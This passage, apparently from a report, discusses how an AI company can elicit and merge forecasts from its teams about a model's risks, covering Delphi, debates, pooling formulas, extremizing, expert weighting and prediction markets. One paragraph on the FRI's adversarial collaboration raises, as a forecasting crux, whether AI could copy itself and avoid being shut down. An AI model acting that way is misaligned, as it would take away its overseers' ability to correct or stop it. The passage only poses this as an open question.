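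Students in the Delphi groups reported the most disagreement, but also the most confidence in their group's answers. Those in ordinary meetings were the least confident. A company therefore needn't hide disagreement to make people trust a forecast. The students liked nominal groups best overall, which could matter for busy staff who have to take part several times a year.

### Evidence that only one team has

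Teams need to share more than their numbers when each has a different part of the evidence. Suppose all five teams know the same four reassuring facts about a model, and each team also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. If every fact is equally important, each team's evidence is reassuring overall, but the company's combined evidence is worrying, with five worrying facts and four reassuring ones.

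Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Keeping the teams' forecasts independent does not help, because their average would be as reassuring as each forecast is on its own, so the teams have to tell each other what they know.

A meeting may not get people to share what they know. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student president. When the facts favouring the best candidate were scattered among the members, most groups did not choose that candidate, although together they had the information to do so. Their discussions tended to support the preferences they had started with.

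Part of the problem is that facts known to more teams are more likely to come up. If each team has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact it knows, a fact known to all five has an 83% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. After the meeting, a typical team would know all four reassuring facts but only about two of the five worrying ones. It would probably still conclude that the model was safe, and would be more confident because the other teams had agreed.

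Delphi can reduce this problem if the facilitator asks for evidence as well as opinions. For instance, each team could list the facts it thinks nobody else has. The facilitator could then circulate these lists before the second round, removing sensitive details where necessary. If the facilitator sends only a median, the worrying facts stay hidden however many rounds there are.

### Several small debates

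Discussion can also work very well. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, asked 5,180 people at a public event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute per question. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

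The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Second answers to questions people hadn't discussed reduced the error by less than 3%, so a second try alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Navajas and colleagues found that averaging the agreed answers of at least three groups was more accurate than averaging their members' first answers. With only one or two groups, the agreed answers were no more accurate. After talking, members of the same group moved closer together, while different groups moved further apart. Averaging revised answers from one person per group therefore gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of revised answers from people in the same group.

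The groups did more than average their numbers. Their agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by applying any of seven simple formulas to the members' first answers, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. In a follow-up experiment, 100 people rated how much different ways of deciding had contributed. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10, well above averaging or following the most confident member. These ratings are self-reported, but they are consistent with the formulas' lower accuracy.

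A company with 25 forecasters could therefore form five groups, each with one person from each of its five teams, and average the groups' answers. Each group would have access to every team's evidence, and a persuasive but mistaken speaker would mislead only one group. The groups would need more than a minute to discuss the question, and they would have to answer before talking to each other.

It is less clear how far the result applies to AI forecasts. Someone who argues that the Eiffel Tower must be taller than a familiar building can convince others quickly, because they know the building too. Navajas and colleagues mention a view that groups should share numbers when making predictions and reasons when solving problems. Deciding whether a model will cross a cyber threshold involves some prediction and some problem-solving, since the teams have to understand the test results before they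 can make predictions from them.

### Discuss together, estimate alone

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") lets experts argue face to face or online without requiring them to agree. Experts first research the question and privately give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows them the group's anonymous answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and of what the question means. Afterward, each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the facilitator combines the estimates with a formula, usually a simple average.

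Keeping the second estimate private makes it easier for people to disagree with their boss after the discussion. The discussion can also reveal that two teams have been answering different questions. If the security team's 70% was for crossing the threshold with human help and the policy team's 5% was for crossing it without help, the teams may not disagree.

In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, nominal groups were the closest method to Delphi, with an average error only slightly higher. Graefe and Armstrong cite one earlier study that found nominal groups more accurate than Delphi and two that found no difference. A company could reasonably choose between the two on practical grounds. Delphi protects people who fear being identified, while nominal groups let people talk, which is better for clearing up a complicated test result.

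### Four months of argument about extinction

Long discussion has produced much less convergence on AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose AI forecasts proved far too cautious in the short run, participants also forecast the risk of human extinction. They forecast alone first, then worked in teams of either superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams. Each team then saw another team's forecasts and reasoning before its members made their final forecasts. The tournament offered prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast accurately.

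Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median final forecasts for AI. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody expected to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other forecasters were.

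That explanation is plausible, but someone who sincerely thinks that only much more capable AI could kill everyone should also give a low probability for the next few years and a high one for 2100.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions about years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median extinction forecast of 0.24% by 2100. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. A lab that scored its teams this way might reward staff for knowing the office consensus rather than for understanding the model.

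### Eight weeks between sceptics and worriers

In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the tournament's participants had too little time to understand the arguments about AI, since they were also forecasting a dozen other things. The institute had already run a more focused study that April and May. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this study, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it.

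Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while all the concerned participants were experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

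| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the project, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They could have learned that from the news without taking part in the project.

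Misunderstanding doesn't explain the rest of the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive, and both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

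The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore over how fast such harm could happen. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

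The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by about 2030, would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagree this much probably can't find any single question that would settle the matter.

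Each group also thought it would learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest that surprising evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but a group whose members wait for one another to change their minds could take a long time to respond to the evidence.

Such stubbornness is not specific to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on research. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and most of the others said it was complicated. The institute had also deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly about AI, so teams in one company, looking at the same model, may be easier to bring together.

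The two groups may not need to agree on a number. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of a disaster killing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, both groups' final forecasts support it.

### Where a shared test would help

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such tests by asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters what they would forecast given hypothetical test results. One question was whether AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

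| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress become three times as fast? | 20% | 8% |
| Will it do so if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects? | 20.5% | 18% |

The imagined test result reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.5, mostly because the superforecasters raised their forecasts. A high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks that take about a day, would have given both groups little new information, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. With so few participants, the medians could easily have been different, but the comparison suggests that some tests are far more useful than others for resolving disagreements.

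The groups remained far apart on what faster progress would do to society. Both estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a COVID-level disaster or a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming progress became three or even ten times as fast raised both groups' forecasts but did not close the gap.

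Part of this may have been a disagreement about words. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split. But superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, because of physical obstacles and human intervention. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on podcast debates about AI, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A clearer question could settle the definitional dispute here, but not the causal one about what AGI could do to the world.

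A company can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking its teams how a test result would change their forecasts. Suppose the policy team, at 5%, and the security team, at 70%, are asked what they would forecast if the model broke into a well-defended test system. If they answer 60% and 80%, they mostly disagree about whether the model could break in, and the company should run the test. If they answer 10% and 90%, a successful break-in would leave them even further apart, so they should discuss why the policy team thinks it would be such weak evidence about attacks on real systems.

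## Formulas for merging forecasts, and what each does to minority views

If teams still disagree after sharing their evidence and running the most useful tests, a company that wants a single number needs a rule for combining their forecasts. The common rules give similar answers when the forecasts are close together, but very different ones when one team is worried about something the others think almost impossible.

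All of these rules need numerical forecasts, because verbal ratings are too vague to average. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that when senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put probabilities on the word "likely", the lowest probability they thought it could mean varied by four orders of magnitude.

### The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

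The mean of probabilities is the sum of the forecasts divided by the number of teams, and the median is the middle forecast. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% forecast has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The company multiplies the odds of all *n* teams together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result *o* back into a probability:

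*o* = [*p₁*/(1 − *p₁*) × … × *pₙ*/(1 − *pₙ*)]^(1/*n*)

merged forecast = *o*/(1 + *o*).

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

In the running example, the five teams forecast 5%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 70%. Their odds are 0.053, 0.25, 0.333, 0.429 and 2.333, which multiply to 0.0044. The fifth root of that product gives merged odds of 0.338, or a probability of about 25%.

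Now suppose the same teams estimate the chance that the model will cause a serious incident. The security team forecasts 30% and the other four forecast 1%. The last column shows what happens if the security team raises its forecast to 90%.

| Rule | 5%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 70% | 30% and four at 1% | 90% and four at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 30% | 6.8% | 18.8% |
| Median | 25% | 1% | 1% |
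| Geometric mean of odds | 25% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The choice of rule hardly matters in the running example, but it could decide what the company does in the incident example. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, the company would take it using the mean but not using either of the other rules. The median would stay at 1% even if the security team were certain that an incident would happen.

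The median does best if the majority is right, but even a small chance that the majority is wrong can favour the mean. Suppose the real chance is exactly either the security team's 30% or the majority's 1%. The mean then has a lower expected squared error than the median if the security team has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right.

The mean gives every team equal weight, so the result depends on how the company is divided into teams. If the company split its security team in two and both halves forecast 70%, the mean in the running example would rise from 30% to 37% without any new evidence.

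The merged forecast can also depend on whether the company merges before or after the teams update on new evidence. Suppose a new test result triples every team's odds. If the teams update first and the company then takes the mean, it gets 50%. If it takes the mean first and then triples the odds, it gets 56%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order, which is one reason some forecasters prefer it.

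*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, also describes a "trimmed" pool, which leaves out some forecasts and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest would give 25% in the running example and 1% in the incident example. Trimming protects the company from a careless or manipulative team, but in the incident example it would discard the only warning.

### One team's zero

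Under the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of 0% makes the merged forecast 0%, whatever the other teams forecast, because the formula multiplies the teams' odds and a 0% forecast has odds of zero. If the policy team in the running example lowered its forecast from 5% to 0%, the merged forecast would fall from 25% to 0%, while the mean would fall only from 30% to 29%. Similarly, a single forecast of 100% makes the merged forecast 100%. If one team forecasts 0% and another 100%, the merged forecast is undefined.

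A company could forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, but very small numbers would still have a large effect. If the policy team stated 0.1%, the merged forecast would be 13%, and if it stated 0.01%, the merged forecast would be 9%. Few people could explain why they chose one of those numbers over the other. A floor of 1% would limit this effect, giving a merged forecast of 20%, but it would be far too high for some of the disasters that companies worry about.

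This sensitivity is sometimes useful. If the policy team has learned that the company has cancelled the model, the team's 0% should override everyone else's forecasts. The company needs to ask why a forecast is very low before putting it into the formula.

### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a coin example to show why forecasts alone don't determine the best way to merge them. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of it and estimate the chance that it has two heads. Suppose both see heads, so both correctly say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right merged forecast is also 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

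A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and says 0%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so the example can also show how well each rule works over many repetitions. The last row doubles the log-odds of the merged forecast, which turns 2/3 into 4/5.

| Merged forecast | Average squared error if they see different flips | Average squared error if they see the same flip |
|---|---|---|
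| One forecaster alone | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Mean of probabilities | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Geometric mean of odds, with log-odds doubled | 0.100 | 0.180 |

If each forecaster sees a separate flip, the mean is too cautious. When both see heads, the mean forecast that the coin has two heads is 67%, although the correct probability is 80%. When one sees heads and the other sees tails, the mean is 33%, although the tails proves that the coin is fair. The geometric mean of odds gets this second case right because a single forecast of 0% makes the merged forecast 0%, and here the 0% forecast is correct.

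Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if forecasters of yes-or-no events are calibrated but sometimes disagree, any weighted average of their probabilities is underconfident. Their 2011 paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions*, extended the result to forecasts of quantities such as temperatures and stock returns.

The amount of underconfidence depends on how much the forecasters disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) puts it at twice their expected disagreement. For squared error, this follows from the diversity identity. A calibrated forecast of *m* should have an average squared error of *m*(1 − *m*). If *m* is the mean of several calibrated forecasts, then

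*m*(1 − *m*) = the forecasters' average squared error + spread,

while the diversity identity gives

actual squared error of the mean = the forecasters' average squared error − spread.

The mean's average squared error is therefore lower than the forecast implies, by twice the spread. In the running example, a forecast of 30% implies an average squared error of 0.21. If the teams were calibrated and usually disagreed by this much, the actual error would be about 0.12.

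But real forecasters are often overconfident, and averaging helps to correct that. Gneiting and Ranjan say this partly explains why simple averages have done so well in practice. Morgan's slides summarize 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in which people gave ranges that should have missed the true answer only 2% of the time, but were consistently too narrow. If a lab's teams are overconfident in the same way, an average that pulls their forecasts towards the middle may be about right, and the lab would make it worse by correcting for underconfidence that isn't there.

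### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a merged forecast further from 50%. A common method is to multiply its log-odds by a factor *k*, which is the same as raising the odds to the power *k*. With *k* = 2, the odds of 0.338 in the running example become 0.114, and the merged forecast falls from 25% to about 10%.

In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so if a forecaster who should say 98% makes a random error, it is likely to be towards the middle. Forecasters also hedge because they know they are missing evidence, but a group whose members have different evidence is missing less than each member is. In the coin example, five people who each saw a different flip come up heads would each say 67%, but the right merged forecast would be 97%.

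Extremizing has also worked on real questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremizing rule on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

How far to extremize a merged forecast, or push it toward 0% or 100%, depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar suggest plain averaging for people who work closely together and a more extreme rule for people who study separate sources. They expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number of forecasters, their expertise and their diversity, and to fall when they collaborate, share resources or face a harder question. So a company that has run several rounds of Delphi should extremize less than one whose teams have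 never discussed their forecasts.

Suppose the policy, training, safety and evaluation teams in the running example all based their low forecasts on one test report. Doubling the log-odds would count that report more than once. If the security team's 70% came from a break-in that only it knew about, the formula would move the company's forecast away from the only new information the company had. If the model then crossed the threshold, the squared error would be 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the plain mean.

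In the incident example, doubling the log-odds turns 2.1% into about 0.05%, a twentieth of the lowest team forecast. If the security team's 30% is right, the company would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 600.

Extremizing can move a merged forecast in the wrong direction as well as by the wrong amount. Moving it away from 50% makes sense if the event seemed equally likely to happen or not before anyone had evidence, as Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar's model assumes. But suppose only one in ten earlier models had crossed such a threshold, and all the teams started from that 10%. A merged forecast of 25% then means that their evidence on balance points towards a crossing, so counting it twice should raise the forecast. With the same five numbers and the same doubling, the company would get 10% if it thinks the teams started at 50%, and about 51% if it thinks they started at 10%.

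A lab could try to avoid these problems by choosing the value of *k* that would have worked best on its past forecasts, but with few past forecasts, it would probably fit *k* to chance events. It would do better to have its teams share their evidence. Gneiting and Ranjan call this the theoretically optimal strategy, and quote a 1995 paper by Philip Dawid and colleagues on why it is rarely possible. The obstacles included the amount of data and "company confidentiality". Confidentiality should be less of an obstacle between teams at the same company, though security restrictions will still prevent them from sharing some evidence.

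### Merging dates

Merging forecasts of when a capability will arrive involves another choice. Suppose one team is sure it will arrive between the start of 2027 and the start of 2029, with every date equally likely, and another is just as sure it will arrive between 2037 and 2039.

The company can average the probabilities for each date. The merged forecast then gives a 50% chance of arrival in 2027–2028, a 50% chance in 2037–2038 and no chance in between. Or the company can average the teams' earliest dates, their median dates and so on. This gives a range from 2032 to 2034, when both teams consider arrival impossible.

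Averaging the dates produces a narrower forecast than averaging the probabilities, which makes it look more useful. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* shows that when the individual forecasts are calibrated, the result is still underconfident, though on average no more spread out than an average of probabilities. Averaging the dates might therefore be better if the teams have similar theories and differ only by small errors. But if a company wants to know whether it should have safeguards ready by 2028, averaging the dates would hide that one team is certain it should.

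### Weighting teams by their record

A simple average gives every team the same weight, which seems wasteful if some are better forecasters. But *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) points out that simple averages, unlike weighted ones, don't need data on past performance.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a well-known method for weighting experts by their answers to calibration questions, whose true answers are already known to whoever runs the exercise or soon will be. For each quantity, such as a benchmark score, experts give the values they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, about one true answer in 20 should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest.

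The expert's statistical accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance.

| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal team | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slightly overconfident team | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Very overconfident team | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Cooke's method multiplies each expert's accuracy score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the result as the expert's weight. The accuracy score varies so much between experts that it usually affects the weight more. A very overconfident team would have almost no influence, so one or two teams can end up deciding the company's forecast, even though the method looks like an average.

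That may be the right outcome if the calibration questions resemble the question the company cares about. But the security team could be bad at predicting benchmark scores and still be the only team that saw the model break into a test system. The merged forecast would then leave out the team's warning because of its poor record on unrelated questions.

In 2014, the psychologists Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a simpler approach, which is to rank people by past accuracy or another sign of ability and average the forecasts of a "select crowd" of the best few, typically about five. This needs less data because the company only has to identify a good group, not measure exactly how much better each member is. It is more useful for choosing among 50 employees than among five teams. The company should also check whether a forecaster it plans to drop makes different mistakes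 from the others, as the AI forecasting experiment by Aitchison and colleagues showed.

Neither approach works well for rare hazards, because too few of them occur to show which forecasters are good. Suppose a company tracks ten independent hazards, each with a true 5% chance of happening. One team gives each the correct 5%, and another gives each 1%. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten happens, in which case the team that underestimated every risk has the better record. Even with 50 such hazards, that team would have the better record 28% of the time.

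A lab can collect more data by asking about near misses, test results and incidents at other companies. These questions resolve more often, but the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament showed that they may not indicate whose estimates of long-term catastrophic risk to trust. A company that uses unequal weights could reasonably limit them to questions like next year's benchmark scores, and keep equal weights, or no merged number, for disasters.

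### The case against combining at all

Some experts on risk think that searching for the right formula is a mistake. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) described climate policy analysts who had tried to calculate the best policy from start to finish and needed a single expert opinion as an input. Keith thought they were in effect preparing tools for "a benevolent world dictator". He argued that when experts' opinions are hard to combine, analysts should take this as a warning and look for another kind of analysis.

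Morgan, who has interviewed many experts about climate and energy, also generally prefers to show the range of their judgments. If experts have very different models of how the science works, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. Morgan's concern applies to the two teams in the example about dates, because the average date of 2033 contradicts both teams' theories.

Morgan also chooses experts to cover the main schools of thought, not to form a representative sample, so an average would depend on how many people the analyst invited from each school. The same could be true in a lab whose teams reflect the work it needs done rather than the range of opinion about AI.

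Merging forecasts also causes problems when the result goes into a calculation whose output isn't proportional to its input. Morgan advises strongly against combining experts' distributions in this case. Suppose one team expects the number of cyberattacks that AI can carry out to double twice next year, and another expects it to double eight times. If the company averages these forecasts, it will prepare for five doublings, or 32 times as many attacks. If it does the calculation for each team separately, it gets 4 and 256 times as many, which average 130. It also learns that its plans depend almost entirely on whether the second team is right.

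One argument for a formula is that an executive who receives separate forecasts will merge them informally anyway, and a formula at least treats the teams the same way each time. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that the reason for consulting several experts is to get as much information as possible. An executive who picks the most persuasive team's forecast uses less of that information than even a crude average does.

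Keith's advice is easier to follow when every team's forecast supports the same decision. But suppose a safeguard in the running example is worth buying only if the probability is above 28%. The mean is above that threshold but the median and the geometric mean of odds aren't, so the decision would depend on which formula the company chose. The company should find out why the teams disagree, and if it still has to choose, it should at least know that reasonable formulas lead to opposite decisions.

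### How the US nuclear regulator handles rival earthquake theories

A nuclear plant needs one estimate of earthquake risk, although seismologists may disagree about which faults are active or how the ground will shake. In 1997, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a procedure for such cases that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) had worked on for four years. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) describes the current version.

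A SSHAC study aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that experts can defend on technical grounds. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from its lower limit to its upper limit. The people involved have separate roles:

- Resource experts present data.
- Proponent experts argue for particular models.
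- A technical integration team questions them and builds the combined estimate.
- A peer review panel follows the whole project and checks that the team considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices.

In the more demanding studies, this takes at least three workshops. At the first, experts identify the data. At the second, proponents of rival models debate the models, and at the third, the integration team defends a preliminary estimate against reviewers' questions. The proponents don't have to agree at the end. The integration team can keep several models as branches of a "logic tree", give each a weight and explain that weight in writing.

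An AI company could do something similar with its five teams. Suppose the integrators conclude that the teams disagree mainly about whether the model really broke into the test system or benefited from a fault in it. They give a real break-in 60% weight and a fault 40%, and they put the chance of crossing the threshold at 65% if the break-in was real and 15% if there was a fault. The merged forecast is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 15% = 45%. Averaging the teams' numbers gives 30%, but the breakdown into two cases also shows which question the company should investigate next. If engineers then find the fault, the forecast falls to 15%.

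The integrators can also leave a model out. Ake and colleagues tell them not to give a small weight to an interpretation they consider indefensible just to include everybody. This prevents a logic tree from filling up with bad ideas, but the team could also throw out a correct minority view. Under the guidelines, the team must document its reasons for every exclusion, and the reviewers check them. Ake and colleagues also warn that experts tend to make their ranges too narrow, partly because published models may not cover everything that could happen.

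No test can prove that a study has captured the full range. Confidence in the result comes from the quality of the procedure and the reviewers' approval, which may not satisfy someone who wants evidence of accuracy. The procedure also takes many experts and extensive documentation. The NRC defines four levels of study, from simple to very demanding, and a lab could hardly run the most demanding one for every model it releases. It could use a small version for most models and save the full procedure for a threshold that would change what the company builds or sells. The estimates would also go out of date much faster than those for earthquakes, because new evidence about AI arrives more quickly.

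### A shared model with separate forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, uses one model but doesn't require its authors to agree on a forecast. Among other events, the model predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates this date in three ways, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Each author chooses their own inputs and weights for the three methods.

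For the second quarter of 2026, the group published each author's inputs and final forecast separately. Daniel Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as productive, and that the gain above normal productivity was doubling every five months. In a simplified version of the model, an automated coder arrives when AI makes programmers 20 times as productive. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

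The authors then adjusted the full model's results for things it leaves out. Kokotajlo moved the arrival of an automated coder one month earlier. Eli Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. A third author thought the model was too confident, and lowered the chance of arrival by January 2030 from 70% to 60% and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Readers can see what the authors share and where their judgments differ, and can put their own inputs into the model online.

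The separate forecasts are not independent, though. Staff surveys at Anthropic had suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought it was longer. Kokotajlo also became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him roughly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledged that its authors might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their beliefs.

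## Forecasts inside organisations: incentives, markets and official numbers

Forecasters can favour convenient inputs without noticing, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged about its own model. In a company, they may also do it on purpose, because a forecast can affect a team's budget, its deadlines and who takes the blame if something goes wrong.

### Why people shade forecasts at work

A forecast made at work can also serve as a request for budget, a promise or a defence. A sales team that expects to sell 100 printers has a reason to forecast 80 if the forecast will set its quota, and 120 if it wants more staff. Chen and Plott (2002) report in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* that Hewlett-Packard also used its official sales forecast in measuring quotas and paying people. They point out that quotas and budgets give employees reasons not to reveal what they know.

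Small distortions add up as a forecast moves through a company. Midas Oracle's *INTEL BUSINESS CASE*, a blog post, quotes a 2007 article by Intel's Jay Hopman, who found that customer information was often biased after passing through the sales, marketing and planning teams. If an honest forecast is 100 and three managers in turn each cut the number they receive by 10% to be safe, the executive at the top sees about 73. Strumpf (2009), in the introduction to *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, writes that middle managers may filter out news that reflects poorly on them, while junior staff have little reason to contradict a manager who could punish them.

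Teams at an AI company probably have similar reasons to shade their forecasts. The directions in this table are inferred from what each team does, not measured.

| Team | What its forecast could affect | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Its computing budget and the release date | High capability when it asks for computing power, low danger when release is close |
| Evaluation | Blame for a missed danger or a delayed launch | Either, depending on which it fears more |
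| Safety | Staff and time for safeguards | Higher risk |
| Security | Its budget and blame for a breach | A greater threat from attackers, but a lower chance that its own controls will fail |
| Policy | Consistency with what the company has told governments | Close to the company's public position |

A team can have reasons to exaggerate some things and play down others, so an executive can't correct for bias by adjusting all of its forecasts in the same direction. Such adjustments can also make matters worse. If the executive routinely halves the security team's forecasts, a team that believes the probability is 35% has a reason to say 70%. When a new head of security honestly says 35%, the executive will treat it as 17.5%.

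Incentives can also lead several teams to shade their forecasts in the same direction, for example when a launch is close and most of the company wants to ship.

Even honest people can confuse a promise with a forecast. Google advised its staff to set quarterly goals that they would meet about 65% of the time. Anyone who treated those goals as predictions would have been wrong about a third of the time.

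### Markets at Hewlett-Packard and Intel

Some companies have tried to counter these incentives by rewarding accuracy. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for instance, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 20 cents then implies a probability of about 20%. An engineer who sees a 50% chance of a missed deadline can buy contracts on it at that price and expect to make 30 cents on each, without contradicting a manager in a meeting.

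*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) cites an early success at Siemens, where a market predicted that a software project would definitely be late while the company's planning tools suggested it could be on time.

Chen and Plott's experiment at Hewlett-Packard ran from 1996 to 1999 and produced 12 forecasts, mostly of a product's monthly sales three months ahead. Between seven and 26 people traded in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance, but to keep trading active the researchers also recruited about five people from the company's laboratories, who knew little about the products. The researchers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges, and a contract paid $1 if the result fell in its range. The markets opened at lunchtime and in the evening for a week to avoid distracting people from their work.

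Hewlett-Packard had official forecasts for eight of the 12 questions, and the market was closer on six of them. The improvement was modest, as the errors that Chen and Plott list average about 20% for the market and 22% for the official forecasts. Better incentives could not help much if everyone overestimated demand. In the worst case, the official forecast for a product was 1,838 units and the market's was 1,794, but the company sold 1,152.

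Intel forecast sales using a mechanism based on pari-mutuel betting, in which the people who backed the winning outcome share the pool of bets. *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (Gillen, Plott and Shum, 2017) found that the mechanism's forecasts were very accurate, especially over short horizons and for products sold through direct channels, and often beat Intel's official forecast. An earlier version of the study, *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* (2014), found that they beat it 59% of the time, so Intel would have lost useful information by discarding its official forecast.

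Hopman reported that the forecasts from Intel's early market trials had up to 20% less error than the official figures, although the two sets of forecasts were not independent. He credited anonymity and incentives with encouraging honest answers. But he also said that everyone knew who had taken part and who had won, even though Intel never published the names. A trader with an unwelcome opinion may therefore have felt less anonymous than the design intended.

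### Google, Ford and a third firm

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) is the largest comparison and covers Google, Ford and an unnamed "Firm X". An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) identifies Firm X as Koch Industries, which makes and transports basic materials, and gives details of all three markets.

| | Google | Ford | Koch Industries |
|---|---|---|---|
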